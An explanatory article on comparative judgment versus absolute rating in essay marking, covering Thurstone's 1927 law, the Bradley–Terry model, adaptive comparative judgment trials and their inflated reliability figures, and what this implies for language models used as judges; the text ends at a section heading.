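# Comparative judgment in human measurement and what it implies for language models as judges

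## Comparing and rating: what the terms mean

Comparative judgment is a method for scoring things, such as essays, that nobody can measure with an instrument. A judge looks at two pieces of work and decides which is better. A statistical model then turns many such decisions, usually from several judges, into a score for every piece. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the method in 1927. British exam boards took it up in the 1990s to compare standards between qualifications, and some schools now use it instead of marking.

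The alternative is absolute rating, which examiners call marking, in which a judge gives one piece of work a mark, level or score on its own. Advocates of comparison think people are bad at this. *Comparative Judgement* (2023), an explainer from the English exam board AQA, gives the example that most people would guess a stranger's height wrong but can say which of two strangers is taller. It is less clear whether the same is true of judging essays. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) argues that the literature treats the psychology behind the method superficially.

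People now make the same claim about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, published by No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgment for schools, reports that the models, like people, are much better at comparing than at rating. To test this, we need to know what "better" means and what else changes when a judge switches from rating to comparing.

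### Three teachers and four essays

Suppose three teachers, Hill, Marsh and Ford, each mark the same four essays out of 20. The marks are invented.

| | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C | Essay D | Teacher's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 13 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Marsh | 17 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| Ford | 15 | 10 | 12 | 7 | 11 |

Marsh gives every essay four marks more than Hill does, so they put the essays in the same order with the same gaps between them. They differ only in severity, a judge's tendency to give the same work lower or higher marks than other judges do. Ford falls between them in severity but, unlike them, prefers essay C to essay B.

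Anyone who has all twelve marks can see how Hill's marking differs from Marsh's. Exam boards rarely have a full set of marks like this. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, point out that in traditional marking usually only one examiner marks each script. If Hill marks essay A and Marsh marks essay B, A gets 13 and B gets 14, so B ranks higher even though all three teachers think A is better.

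Now the teachers compare the essays in pairs instead of marking them. Four essays make six pairs, so three teachers make eighteen decisions. If they choose in line with their marks, A wins nine times, B five, C four and D never. Hill and Marsh make the same choice in all six pairs, so their choices would not show which of them is the severe marker.

The reason is subtraction. Think of a mark as a sum:

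mark = quality of the essay + the teacher's offset + a passing error

When Hill compares A with B, Hill's offset is in both sums, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving the difference in quality plus Hill's passing errors. Jones and Davies (2023) make the same point in *Comparative judgement in education research*, explaining that an assessor can only choose A or B and so has no room to be lenient.

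Comparison cancels a judge's offset only when it applies equally to both essays. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, require that judges use shared criteria to judge differences in quality and that one decision not influence the next. Ford's preference for C has nothing to do with severity, so it remains after the switch to comparison, as would a teacher's dislike of long essays.

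Comparison is also not the only way to correct for differences in severity between teachers. Subtracting each teacher's average from that teacher's marks turns both Hill's and Marsh's marks into +4, +1, −1 and −4. Benton and Gallacher note that exam boards could do this with real marks, because on-screen systems already assign scripts to examiners at random, so a low average probably reflects a severe examiner rather than a weak batch. Even if comparison beats raw marks, then, it may not beat marks corrected in this way.

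But a comparison carries no information about level. If the pass mark is 10, essay C fails with Hill and passes with Marsh, and we can't tell from the eighteen decisions who is right, because four excellent essays and four poor ones could produce the same wins. Assessors have to bring in a standard from outside. Jones and Davies describe the usual way, which is to mix in scripts whose grades are already known.

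### Agreement, reliability and validity

Whether Hill and Marsh agree depends on the definition. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues are preparing new reporting guidelines because researchers keep confusing these terms. Their paper, *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (2026), defines agreement as the degree to which scores are identical. By that definition, Hill and Marsh do not agree on a single essay. The *Assessment Glossary* from NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, has a separate entry for raters who put works in the same order, which Hill and Marsh do perfectly.

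Which of the two matters depends on how the scores are used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* gives the rule for people who rate photographs, and it holds for essays too. A constant gap between raters does little harm if the scores are used to pick out the highest and lowest in a ranking, but it ruins the selection if they are used to choose everything above a fixed score. An ordinary correlation coefficient doesn't reflect such a gap, so it is exactly 1 between Hill's marks and Marsh's.

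Reliability is the degree to which the final scores would come out the same with other judges or on another occasion. If three new teachers compared the four essays, A would probably stay on top and D at the bottom, but B and C, at five wins to four, could easily change places. One way to estimate reliability is the split-half method. As Jones and Davies describe it, researchers divide the judges at random into two groups, build a separate set of scores from each group's decisions, and correlate the two sets. They repeat this about a hundred times and take the median correlation. Other coefficients estimate reliability from a single set of scores, and readers easily mistake them for measures of something else. AQA, for instance, describes one of them, scale separation reliability, as a degree of agreement between assessors.

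Reliability also depends on how much the works differ in quality. Pittelkow and colleagues express it as the variation between the things measured divided by the total variation in the measurements. The same teachers, judging the same way, would look reliable on four essays of very different quality and unreliable on four of nearly equal quality. Reliability figures from different sets of work are therefore hard to compare, whatever method produced them.

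Validity concerns whether the scores reflect the quality they were meant to measure. NCME defines it more carefully, as whether evidence and theory support a given interpretation of the scores for a given use. If all three teachers favor neat handwriting, their decisions will match and the scores will be the same next week, but the scale will partly measure penmanship.

Word count could hardly be more reliable as a measurement, because counting an essay's words twice gives the same number. It can also predict human scores fairly well, although few teachers would say that length is what they mean by good writing. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) fitted word count to 100 essays with human scores, then used it alone to predict the scores that human raters had given to American school essays on a scale from 1 to 6. The predictions reached a quadratic weighted kappa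 of 0.688, where 1 means identical scores and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The averaged scores of the three best of 18 freely downloadable language models, fitted in the same way, reached 0.621. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 with no fitting, on a subsample of 50 essays.

So high reliability does not establish validity. Whitehouse (2013), in *Testing the validity of judgements about geography essays*, observed that earlier studies of comparative judgment had reported highly reliable rankings without examining the criteria judges used. Whitehouse analysed short notes that 23 teachers and examiners typed after their decisions. They generally described geographical knowledge in the language of the official mark scheme, which they had not been given for the task. This is decent evidence of validity, but it covers only what judges wrote about their decisions, and something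 like handwriting might influence a judge who never mentions it.

### Why several judgments beat one

Averaging the three teachers' marks gives the essays scores of 15, 11.3, 10.7 and 7. These scores put the essays in the same order as the eighteen comparisons did, with B and C again close together, although nobody compared essays to produce them.

Averaging works because each judgment contains some error peculiar to one judge on one occasion. When the errors are independent, some raise an essay's rating and others lower it, so they partly cancel, while the essay's quality affects every judgment. If a single judge's ratings have reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* independent judges as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* gives a typical example, in which three evaluators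 rated chatbots' answers about the period after spinal surgery. For the quality of the answers, reliability was 0.524 with one rater and 0.768 for the average of three, as the formula predicts. For relevance, on which the raters agreed very little, averaging raised reliability from 0.154 to only 0.353, which is still too low to be much use.

More judgments can also bring scores closer to an outside measure. In a study by Benton and Gallacher, 17 examiners marked each of 150 English essays from the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England take at 16. One examiner's marks correlated with the same pupils' coursework at 0.482, the average of two at 0.556 and the average of all 17 at 0.660. The second examiner accounted for 0.074 of the total gain of 0.178.

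An essay's score also becomes more precise as the essay is compared more times. According to Jones and Davies, a common guideline is to collect ten times as many comparisons as there are works. Each comparison involves two works, so judges look at each work about twenty times, whereas a marker usually looks at an exam script once. A study that didn't equalize the number of looks would find comparison more reliable than marking even if comparing had no advantage of its own.

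The formula's weak point is its assumption of independence. If all three teachers give higher marks for neat handwriting, their average mark will be higher for it too, and adding a fourth teacher with the same bias won't correct this.

### When the judge is a language model

A language model judge is a language model asked to rate or compare work by people or other models. Developers use such judges heavily to evaluate other models' answers, because they can grade far more answers than people could. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample instructions for the two usual formats. In the first, the model reads a single answer and gives it a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In the second, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The first is absolute rating, which engineers call pointwise judging, and the second is comparative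 judgment, which they call pairwise judging. Rating scales vary a good deal. The instructions in *The Format is the Filter* (2026) include a simple accept or reject, a five-point scale and a scale from 0 to 100.

Language models also differ in severity, and by more than trained examiners do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the most severe 189 below. Yet all twelve models' marks correlated about equally well with the human marks, at between 0.47 and 0.56. On a set of English essays, the models' averages spread over 15 to 33% of the score range, while two trained people differed by about 1%. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found much the same with online comments. Nine models differed from people in how readily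 they marked comments as hateful, but a scale built from the models' ratings alone put the comments in nearly the same order as the human ratings did (a rank correlation of 0.916).

Removing severity is a weaker reason to use comparison with models than with examiners. Severity put essays A and B in the wrong order only because different teachers had marked them. If Hill had marked all four essays, the marks would have been low but the order would have been right. A single model can mark every essay, and a constant offset in its marks doesn't change the ranking. Severity still matters when there is a fixed pass mark or when scores from different models are mixed. This mixing can happen unintentionally when the scores come from different versions of the same model. Sunkavalli measured a drop of 133 points on the same essays between two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

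Models also tend to crowd their scores into the middle of the scale, a problem that comparison might reduce. In the tests by Rangel and Davalos, 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4 out of 6, compared with 85% of the human scores. This produces many ties, which a judge who must choose between two essays has to break. It is hard to tell whether such a choice contains any information by looking at the choice alone. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two OpenAI models 29 tasks, fifty times in each format, and found that the models often picked a winner even when their own average scores differed little. Comparing may bring out distinctions that a coarse scale hides, or the models may pick a winner only because the instructions require one.

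An outside measure could separate these readings, as well as the other explanations of the human result. Researchers could give one model the same essays and the same amount of reading in both formats, correct the ratings for severity where it matters, and check both sets of scores against an independent measure, such as the pupils' results in another exam. If the comparison scores still agree better with that measure, the act of comparing helps. Researchers could then add more calls to the model, or other models, to see whether the scores move closer to the outside measure or only become steadier. People who compare may gain because the task is easier, because severity no longer affects the scores, and because many independent judgments are pooled. Which of these causes are also present when the judge is a language model?

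## Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, 1927

In 1927 Thurstone published a law that links how often people prefer one thing to another with how far apart the two things lie on a scale. His paper sets out a way of measuring and reports no experiment on whether people compare more reliably than they rate. People still cite the law for the claim that they do. For example, *Comparative Separation* (2026), which recommends comparisons over labels for annotating data, says the law established this. Evidence for the claim has to come from other work.

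### From wavering choices to distances

If you ask someone which of two handwriting samples is better, and ask again next week, the answer may change. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone used these changes to build a scale. He supposed that each look at a sample produces an impression of its quality, and that this impression varies from one look to the next. He called the impression a "discriminal process", a deliberately vague name that left open whether it was mental, neural or chemical.

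The most common impression of a sample gives its scale value, S, which is its position on the scale. The standard deviation of its impressions is its discriminal dispersion, σ, which differs between samples. In *Psychophysical Analysis*, a companion paper from the same year, Thurstone gave the example of beautiful but unusual handwriting, which people would judge less consistently than plain handwriting.

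Now a judge compares samples 1 and 2, and picks sample 1 whenever it makes the better impression at that moment. Over many comparisons, the difference between the two impressions averages S1 − S2. It also varies, because both impressions do, and its standard deviation is

√(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

Here r is the correlation between the two impressions' deviations in the same comparison. It is zero if an unusually good impression of one sample has no bearing on the impression of the other.

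If the differences follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the share of comparisons that sample 1 wins shows how many standard deviations the average difference lies above zero. Thurstone called this number x12. A win rate of 50% gives an x12 of 0, 84% gives about 1 and 98% about 2. Multiplying x12 by the standard deviation turns it into a distance, and this is the law:

S1 − S2 = x12 · √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

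Nobody can observe an impression, so nobody can check directly whether impressions follow a normal curve. Thurstone made normality part of the scale's definition, by spacing the items in whatever way makes one judge's impressions of each item normal. This would be circular with only two items, but with more, a single spacing has to work for all of them at once, and there may be none that does.

### The five cases

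The full law has too many unknowns to solve. Each pair of items gives one equation, but if r can differ from pair to pair, each pair also adds an unknown. Thurstone described five cases of the law, mostly making each simpler than the last by adding assumptions.

| Case | What it adds | Distance S1 − S2 |
|---|---|---|
| I | One judge compares every pair many times; r is the same for all pairs | x12 · √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2) |
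| II | A group of judges each compare every pair once; impressions are normal across the group | the same |
| III | r is zero | x12 · √(σ1² + σ2²) |
| IV | The dispersions differ only a little | 0.707 · x12 · (σ1 + σ2) |
| V | All the dispersions are equal, and serve as the unit | 1.414 · x12 |

Case I needs at least five items, which make ten pairs, enough to find the nine unknowns: four scale values, four dispersions and r. The fifth item provides the zero point and the unit. In Case V only the scale values are unknown, and a researcher can work them out by hand.

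Case V's assumption of equal dispersions is a strong one. If one item beats another 84% of the time and both have a dispersion of 1, they are 1.41 apart. If both have a dispersion of 2, the same win rate puts them 2.81 apart, because with more noise it takes a bigger gap to produce the same win rate. Thurstone considered Case V good enough for "rather coarse scaling" and wanted researchers to test the assumption before relying on it. Even so, comparative judgment in education is based on Case V, as *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* notes. Mosteller, a statistician, showed in 1951 that when only one item breaks the assumption, the usual calculation misplaces that item but still spaces the others correctly.

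### A prediction that can fail

Suppose essay A beats essay B 69% of the time, and B beats essay C 84% of the time. The values of x are 0.50 and 0.99, so under Case V, A is about 0.70 above B, and B is about 1.41 above C. Distances along a line add up, so A is 2.11 above C. Dividing by 1.414 gives an x of 1.49, so A should beat C 93% of the time.

This is a test because the calculation did not use any comparison between A and C. If judges preferred A to C only 75% of the time, no placement of the three essays on a line would fit Case V. Perhaps the judges looked for different qualities in different pairs, or one essay drew much more varied impressions than the others. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later recalled looking for this kind of theory, one that could restore results erased from the table.

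In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), Thurstone tested the law on a subject where it might well have failed. He gave 239 Chicago undergraduates all 210 pairings of 21 nationalities and ethnic groups and asked which group in each pair they would rather associate with. He calculated a Case V scale from their answers, then used the scale to calculate what share of students should have preferred each group in each pair. These shares differed from the actual ones by an average of 3 percentage points. For comparison, the form repeated 21 of the pairs, and the actual shares shifted by an average of 2 points between the first and second answers.

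That is a good fit for a scale with only 20 distances, although Thurstone built the scale from all the answers and so was not predicting unseen results. It suggests that the students' choices lined up fairly well along one dimension. The students were not asked to rate the groups one at a time, so we can't tell from this result whether they would have done worse at that.

### When the judges fall into camps

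Thurstone first defined the law for a single judge who compares each pair hundreds of times. Few people would do that with essays, so researchers pool the decisions of a group, as in Case II. (It is not obvious which of the two situations repeated calls to a language model resemble, or whether their answers fluctuate in Thurstone's sense at all.)

The scale's definition guarantees that one judge's impressions are normally distributed, but pooling judgments from different people requires assuming that the group's combined impressions are too. Thurstone thought this assumption safe if the group was "not split in some curious way with prejudices" about parts of the work. In the 1928 results, the law fitted worst for comparisons involving Jews, with an average error of 6 points. Jewish students made up 15% of the group and Thurstone described prejudice against them as common among the rest, so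 opinions may have formed two clusters instead of one. As another example, Thurstone later wrote that nobody should expect a group's liking for oysters to follow a normal curve.

An invented example shows how much a split among judges can distort Case V's estimates. All the judges see essay A as one unit better than essay B, and every dispersion is 1. Essay C is written in slang. Half the judges love it and place C three units above B, while the other half hate it and place C three units below B. Overall, C beats B 50% of the time and loses to A 54% of the time. From those two results, Case V estimates that A and B are almost equal and predicts that A will win 54% of their direct comparisons. The judges actually prefer A 76% of the time.

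A researcher who had compared A with B directly would at least notice the misfit. But if all the judges shared a prejudice, such as a taste for neat handwriting, the researcher would not notice it, because their choices would still fit a single line.

Pooling also makes it harder to tell how many independent opinions the data contain. Thurstone's 239 students made some 50,000 choices, but a student who had an unusual view of one item brought it to all 20 comparisons involving that item. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistics, considers it more realistic to treat comparisons by the same person as dependent.

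### Mood and contrast

A judge in a generous mood sees both samples as better than usual, which makes the correlation r positive. But a very good sample can make the one beside it look worse, which makes r negative.

If two essays are 1.41 apart and each has a dispersion of 1, the better essay wins 84% of the time when r is zero. It wins 92% of the time when r is 0.5, because the judge's mood affects both essays and cancels, as Hill's severity did. When r is −0.5, it wins only 79% of the time.

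Under Thurstone's law, comparing can be more accurate than rating. If a teacher marks one essay in a good mood and the other in a bad one, the change in mood affects the gap between the marks. Comparing the essays side by side largely avoids this. Contrast has the opposite effect on accuracy, and the law doesn't determine which effect is larger. Thurstone guessed that contrast was slight for complicated things like handwriting, and in practice set r to zero.

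Win rates don't determine r either if r is the same for every pair and the dispersions are equal. Changing r then multiplies all the distances by the same factor, and the scale fits equally well.

### The logistic version

Thurstone had to look up x in printed tables, because the area under a normal curve has no simple formula. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model that does have one. If A and B have scores βA and βB, then

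chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB))

In this model, odds multiply. In the earlier example, A beats B 69% of the time, or at odds of about 2.2 to 1, and B beats C at odds of 5.25 to 1. A should therefore beat C at odds of about 11.7 to 1, or 92% of the time. Thurstone's version gave 93%.

Andrich, in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (1978), reported that the two curves, once in matching units, differ by less than 0.01 at every point. A difference that small would be very hard to detect in data like Thurstone's, since with 239 answers a share near one half is uncertain by about 0.03. Researchers usually choose between the curves for convenience. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), which describes software for such data, uses the Bradley–Terry family partly because it is easier to compute and gives nearly the same estimates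 as Case V. Other curves are possible too, and *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) treats them as one family, in which the chance of winning depends only on differences between scores.

Andrich also gave the judge's mood or severity its own term, τ, which cancels in a comparison. Andrich suggested that Thurstone's assumption of zero correlation had worked so well because the errors that remain after this shared part cancels may really be unrelated.

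The same algebra can remove severity from separate judgments. Andrich showed this with the Rasch model, a formula from mental testing, for people who agree or disagree with statements. It works for teachers who pass or fail essays too. Suppose the odds that a teacher passes essay A are e^(βA − τ), and the odds for essay B are e^(βB − τ). Look only at the teachers who pass one of these essays and fail the other. The odds that A is the one they pass are

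e^(βA − τ) / e^(βB − τ) = e^(βA − βB)

The teacher's severity cancels out, leaving the Bradley–Terry formula. With the numbers above, 69% of these teachers would pass A, whether they are severe or lenient. But a teacher who passes both essays, or fails both, gives no information about which is better, whereas a comparison makes every teacher choose.

Andrich cites some existing evidence that the two methods agree. In a study by Wainer, Fairbank and Hough, also from 1978, paired comparisons and separate responses gave equivalent scale values for the same items, after an adjustment for the zero point and unit.

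### What Thurstone thought of rating

Thurstone preferred comparisons and explained why in 1929, in *Fechner's Law and the Method of Equal-Appearing Intervals*. Thurstone asked 101 people to sort 96 cards printed with dots into ten piles, evenly spaced by how dense the dots looked, which is much like rating the cards on a ten-point scale. The cards with the fewest dots, 68, went into the lowest pile 246 times out of 404. Thurstone blamed the method for this bunching, since anyone who would have placed a card even lower had no lower pile to use. Thurstone also worried that people try to keep the piles about equal in size, so that a card's place depends on which other cards are in the set.

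These are good reasons to distrust the spacing of ratings, and they led Thurstone to call paired comparison "probably the best of all the psychophysical methods". But nobody in the experiment compared cards in pairs, and the sorting worked rather well. The typical pile for each card rose almost exactly with the logarithm of the number of dots, as an old law of perception had predicted.

### Hevner's three methods

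Kate Hevner, a psychologist working under Thurstone's supervision, compared the methods in *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods* (1930). She had 370 students sort 72 handwritten samples of the phrase "A very good explanation" into eleven piles from best to worst. The students also ranked 20 of those samples in order of merit and compared the same 20 in all 190 possible pairs. Hevner gave them three criteria: neatness, an even slant and evenly formed letters.

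Ranking and comparing produced practically the same scale. When Hevner plotted their scores against each other, they fell along a straight line. Both sets followed a curve when plotted against the scores from the piles. Hevner pointed to the same bunching at the ends that Thurstone had seen with the dots.

Hevner judged the comparison and ranking scales superior, partly because they agreed with each other and partly because they passed Thurstone's test. Win rates calculated from the scales differed from the actual ones by an average of 2.4 points for comparisons and 1.2 for rankings. Sorting into piles remained untested because nobody had yet devised a version of the test for it, and Hevner wrote that a final decision would have to wait until someone did.

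The agreement between ranking and comparing is also less impressive than it looks, because Hevner converted each ranking into wins and losses and then put both sets of results through the same Case V formula. The pile scores were simple medians, so some of the curve may come from the difference in arithmetic. Each student also judged a sample 19 times in the pairs but placed it only once in the piles. Hevner had no outside measure of the handwriting to show which scale was closer to the truth. Her most useful result may be that ranking gave the same scale as comparison and took less of the students' time.

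### Laming's argument that all judgment is comparison

Advocates also cite Donald Laming, a British experimental psychologist who argues that people have no stable internal scale for rating things. His *Relativity in Human Judgment* (2025) starts from experiments of the 1950s. In one of them, Irwin Pollack played tones one at a time, about 25 seconds apart, and asked listeners to identify each by number. They made no mistakes with up to four different tones. Errors increased with more tones, and however many Pollack used, listeners did no better than if they could tell about five apart. Yet people who hear two tones in quick succession can detect differences so small that about 2,000 fit into the same range of pitch.

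In 1972, Braida and Durlach tested whether listeners name tones better when the tones are spaced further apart. They used ten tones of different loudness, set anywhere from 0.25 to 6 decibels apart. Wider spacing helped at first, but listeners soon reached a limit. This is a problem for the model researchers get when they extend Thurstone's Case V to naming single items. In that model, each tone produces an impression with a fixed amount of noise, so wider spacing should keep helping.

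Laming's explanation is that listeners judge each tone against the one before. When people in experiments put numbers on loudness, they often gave the same number when a tone repeated, and their answers varied much more when the new tone was very different from the last. If markers work the same way, an essay's mark depends partly on which essay came before it. Comparative judgment would at least replace that accidental comparison with one the researcher has chosen and recorded.

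The same book has evidence that an explicit comparison isn't always needed. In 1928 Wever and Zener asked people to judge lifted weights, either against a standard weight each time or without one. The judgments were about equally precise, and Pfaffmann found the same with salt solutions in 1935. Laming suggests that people used the items they had just judged in place of the missing standard. A teacher who marks many similar essays in a row might do the same, and lose little by not seeing them in pairs.

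Laming warns that results with tones don't necessarily carry over to exam scripts. One difference is that a listener can hold one tone in mind while hearing another, but a judge who has read two long essays has to remember the first while deciding. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* reports the assessment researcher Tom Bramley's suggestion that judges in this position may fall back on an internal standard, which comparison was meant to make unnecessary.

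Laming wrote that all judgments are comparisons, and then that these comparisons are "little better than ordinal", meaning that people can say which of two things is greater but hardly by how much. Those who quote the first claim tend to leave out the second. Laming's own advice for exams was to ask only questions that examiners can mark objectively.

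## Adaptive comparative judgment in exam marking and the test of its reliability figures

In 2004 Alastair Pollitt proposed replacing exam marking with comparison. He had studied Thurstone's method at Cambridge Assessment, the University of Cambridge department that runs several exam boards. In the trials that followed, software chose each new pair to compare based on the results so far, and the researchers reported reliabilities of 0.95 and above, higher than essay marking usually achieves. In 2015 Tom Bramley, also of Cambridge Assessment, showed that choosing pairs this way can itself raise the reported reliability.

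### Pollitt's case against marking

An examiner who applies a grade description such as "shows a thorough understanding" has to decide what counts as thorough. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, quotes Pollitt's account that examiners do this by comparing the new piece with other pupils' work that they imagine or remember. The remembered work may not be typical of the grade, and each examiner remembers different work. Pollitt's remedy was to have the examiner compare two real pieces, so that the examiner's own standard would cancel out, as Hill's did.

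Pollitt also distrusted marks that add up many small decisions, because he thought this made them more reliable but less valid. Whitehouse and Pollitt illustrate the problem with a geography essay from the AS level, an exam for pupils in their first year of A-level study. Examiners had to combine three schemes: general levels for any essay, a list of relevant facts, and levels for that particular question. Seven of the fifteen marks were for knowledge and eight for skills such as analysis, but examiners had little guidance on how these marks fitted the levels. On a similar question, two examiners' marks had correlated at only 0.59.

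Whitehouse and Pollitt acknowledge that a mark scheme has the clear advantage of showing teachers and pupils what earns marks. A list of wins and losses doesn't explain why an essay came 300th.

The practical obstacle was the number of pairs, since *N* essays make *N*(*N* − 1)/2 of them and 564 essays make 158,766. Even small trials were awkward to run on paper. In 2006 a team at Goldsmiths, University of London, sat six judges at a table with twenty design portfolios and asked each to make 40 comparisons. The resulting order agreed well with the one from an earlier project (a rank correlation of 0.89), but judges kept having to wait for portfolios that someone else was reading.

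### How the adaptive procedure works

The Goldsmiths team moved the portfolios onto a website and worked with Pollitt and a software company, TAG Learning, to automate the pairing. Judging runs in rounds, each of which ends when every piece of work has appeared in at least one more comparison.

The software pairs the work at random in the first round. The next few are "Swiss" rounds, named after a type of chess tournament, in which it pairs pieces that have the same number of wins. After three or four rounds there are enough results to fit the Bradley–Terry model and give each piece a provisional score. The software then calculates how many wins that score predicts against the opponents the piece has met. It raises the score if the piece has won more often than predicted and lowers it if the piece has won less often. The software repeats this for all the pieces until the scores settle.

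From then on it pairs pieces with similar scores, because close comparisons are more informative. If one piece has a probability *p* of winning, the statistical information in the comparison is *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 when the pieces are evenly matched and less than 0.05 when one wins 95% of the time. The Goldsmiths software aimed for a gap of 0.67 logits, the unit of Bradley–Terry scores. At that gap the better piece wins about two times in three. Judges find such a pair easier to decide than an evenly matched one, and the comparison still gives 90% of the maximum information.

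Rules for when to stop judging vary. The Goldsmiths system ran until the results met preset conditions, which took 17 rounds. In the AQA study described below, judges stopped after about 150 comparisons each. RM Compare's *Adaptivity*, a page from the company that now sells a version of the Goldsmiths software, explains that administrators can stop at any time, for example when they reach the reliability they want. Stopping at a target reliability is safe only if the reliability figure is accurate at that point.

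The software also checks for judges who disagree with the rest. It measures how far each decision was from the model's prediction, so a judge who prefers an essay that the others place much lower gets a large discrepancy. It then averages each judge's squared discrepancies, scaled so that the expected value is 1. The judges in the AQA study averaged 0.78. Whitehouse and Pollitt took this as a sign of agreement, but their software had fitted one score for every six decisions, so the scores would have followed the decisions fairly closely anyway.

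Four of the 23 AQA judges stood out as inconsistent with the others. They tended to be slow, and two of them taught only at GCSE level. Whitehouse and Pollitt concluded that judges should be teaching at the level they judge, although two people are weak evidence for that. The consistency check measures disagreement with the majority, so the software would flag a judge who noticed a factual error that everyone else missed.

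### The Goldsmiths and AQA trials

| | Goldsmiths | AQA |
|---|---|---|
| Work judged | 357 design and technology portfolios | 564 geography essays |
| Judges | 28 | 23 |
| Comparisons | 3,416 | 3,519 |
| Share of all possible pairs | 5.4% | 2.2% |
| Appearances per piece of work | 19 | 12.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | almost 3 | 4.96 |
| Typical error in a score | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Reported reliability | 0.95 | 0.97 |

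The Goldsmiths portfolios came from 17 schools. Each portfolio recorded seven hours of a pupil's design work in drawings, photographs, video, sound and text. Such work is hard to capture in a list of criteria. Most of the judges were teachers at those schools. They found comparing faster than marking, and some thought it fairer because many people saw each portfolio.

The AQA essays were about whether "soft" engineering manages river floods better than "hard" engineering. Judges typically took a little over two minutes per pair. From the fourth round, the software kept one essay from each pair on the screen and replaced the other, so judges had only one new essay to read. This saves time, but one decision can more easily influence the next, and the model assumes that decisions are independent.

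Whitehouse and Pollitt compared their reliability of 0.97, which they called very high, with the 0.59 for marking. But the 0.59 is the correlation between one marker and another, while the 0.97 is for scores that each pool about twelve comparisons. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of twelve such markers would have a reliability of about 0.95. Whitehouse and Pollitt object that a correlation makes marking look more reliable than it is because it leaves out differences in severity. That is true when one examiner marks each script, but averaging twelve examiners would even out most of those differences.

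The scores correlated with the essays' original marks at 0.63. Whitehouse and Pollitt considered this very low and contrasted it with an Australian study of 30 children's stories, in which comparison and marking correlated at 0.92. We can't tell from this low figure whether comparison or marking was at fault, since marks as unreliable as those in geography can't correlate very highly with anything.

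The other question was how much judging time the method would need. For the whole exam, with 23,000 entries, Whitehouse and Pollitt estimated that 60 judges would need nearly 15 hours each to compare the answers to one essay question. At two minutes and 13 seconds per comparison, that is enough for each essay to appear about twice. For each to appear 12.5 times, as in the study, the judges would need nearly 90 hours each. Adaptive pairing therefore mattered a good deal, because it promised the same reliability from fewer comparisons.

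### Scale separation reliability

The reliability that both trials reported is scale separation reliability, the estimated share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error:

scale separation reliability = (observed variance − mean squared error) / observed variance

The observed variance is the square of the scores' standard deviation. The mean squared error comes from the standard error that the model attaches to each score. The AQA scores had a standard deviation of 4.96, so their variance was 24.6. Their typical error was 0.81, so the mean squared error was 0.66. The reliability was therefore (24.6 − 0.66) / 24.6 = 0.97.

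This calculation uses only the spread of the scores and the size of the errors, both from the same analysis, so the researchers don't need a second group of judges or any outside measure. If the spread were half as wide and the errors the same, the reliability would be 0.89.

The scores were also spread very widely. The best AQA essay scored 10.5 logits and the worst −12.7, so by the model's formula the worst essay would beat the best about once in 12 billion comparisons. An essay one standard deviation above the average would beat an average essay 99.3% of the time. Geography teachers may agree that closely about pupils' essays on flood management, but their marks did not show such agreement.

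### How choosing close pairs stretches the scale

If all the essays are equally good and the judges toss a coin for each decision, about one essay in sixteen will win all of its first four comparisons by luck. Under random pairing, these lucky essays then meet ordinary opponents, win about half the time, and drift back toward the average score. Under adaptive pairing, the software matches them with each other. They still win about half the time, but their scores stay high because their opponents' scores are high. Unlucky essays keep their low scores in the same way. Comparisons between the top and the bottom would expose the mistake, but the software avoids them because its provisional scores imply that the higher-scoring essay would almost certainly win.

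This happens even when the essays differ in quality. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) explains that when two strong essays are compared, one has to win, and its score rises steeply because its opponent was strong. Many more comparisons would correct the error, but these studies have few per essay. The paper also shows that the model gives the same scores for the same set of results, however the software chose the pairs. But adaptive pairing makes misleading sets of results more likely.

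Stretching the scale raises the reliability coefficient because the errors don't grow in proportion to the spread. An essay's standard error is roughly 1 / √(the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over its comparisons). Twelve comparisons at predicted odds of 2 to 1 therefore give an error of about 0.6 logits, whether the whole scale is 4 logits long or 23.

Simulation can show how much adaptive pairing inflates the reliability coefficient, because the researcher sets the true quality of each essay and knows what the coefficient should be. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, reported that the inflation could be substantial, and that the coefficient could exceed 0.8 even with random data, for which the correct value is zero.

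Around the same time, the company behind the Goldsmiths software (by then called Digital Assess) ran a check with real judges, which Kimbell describes. Two separate panels compared the same essays from the International Baccalaureate, a qualification for school leavers. The reported reliability was 0.95. If that were right, the two panels' scores should have correlated at about 0.95, but they correlated at 0.64. The gap was much smaller in two studies of mathematics that used the same software, where reliability was around 0.9 and the panels correlated at 0.86 and 0.87.

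### The test on 150 English essays

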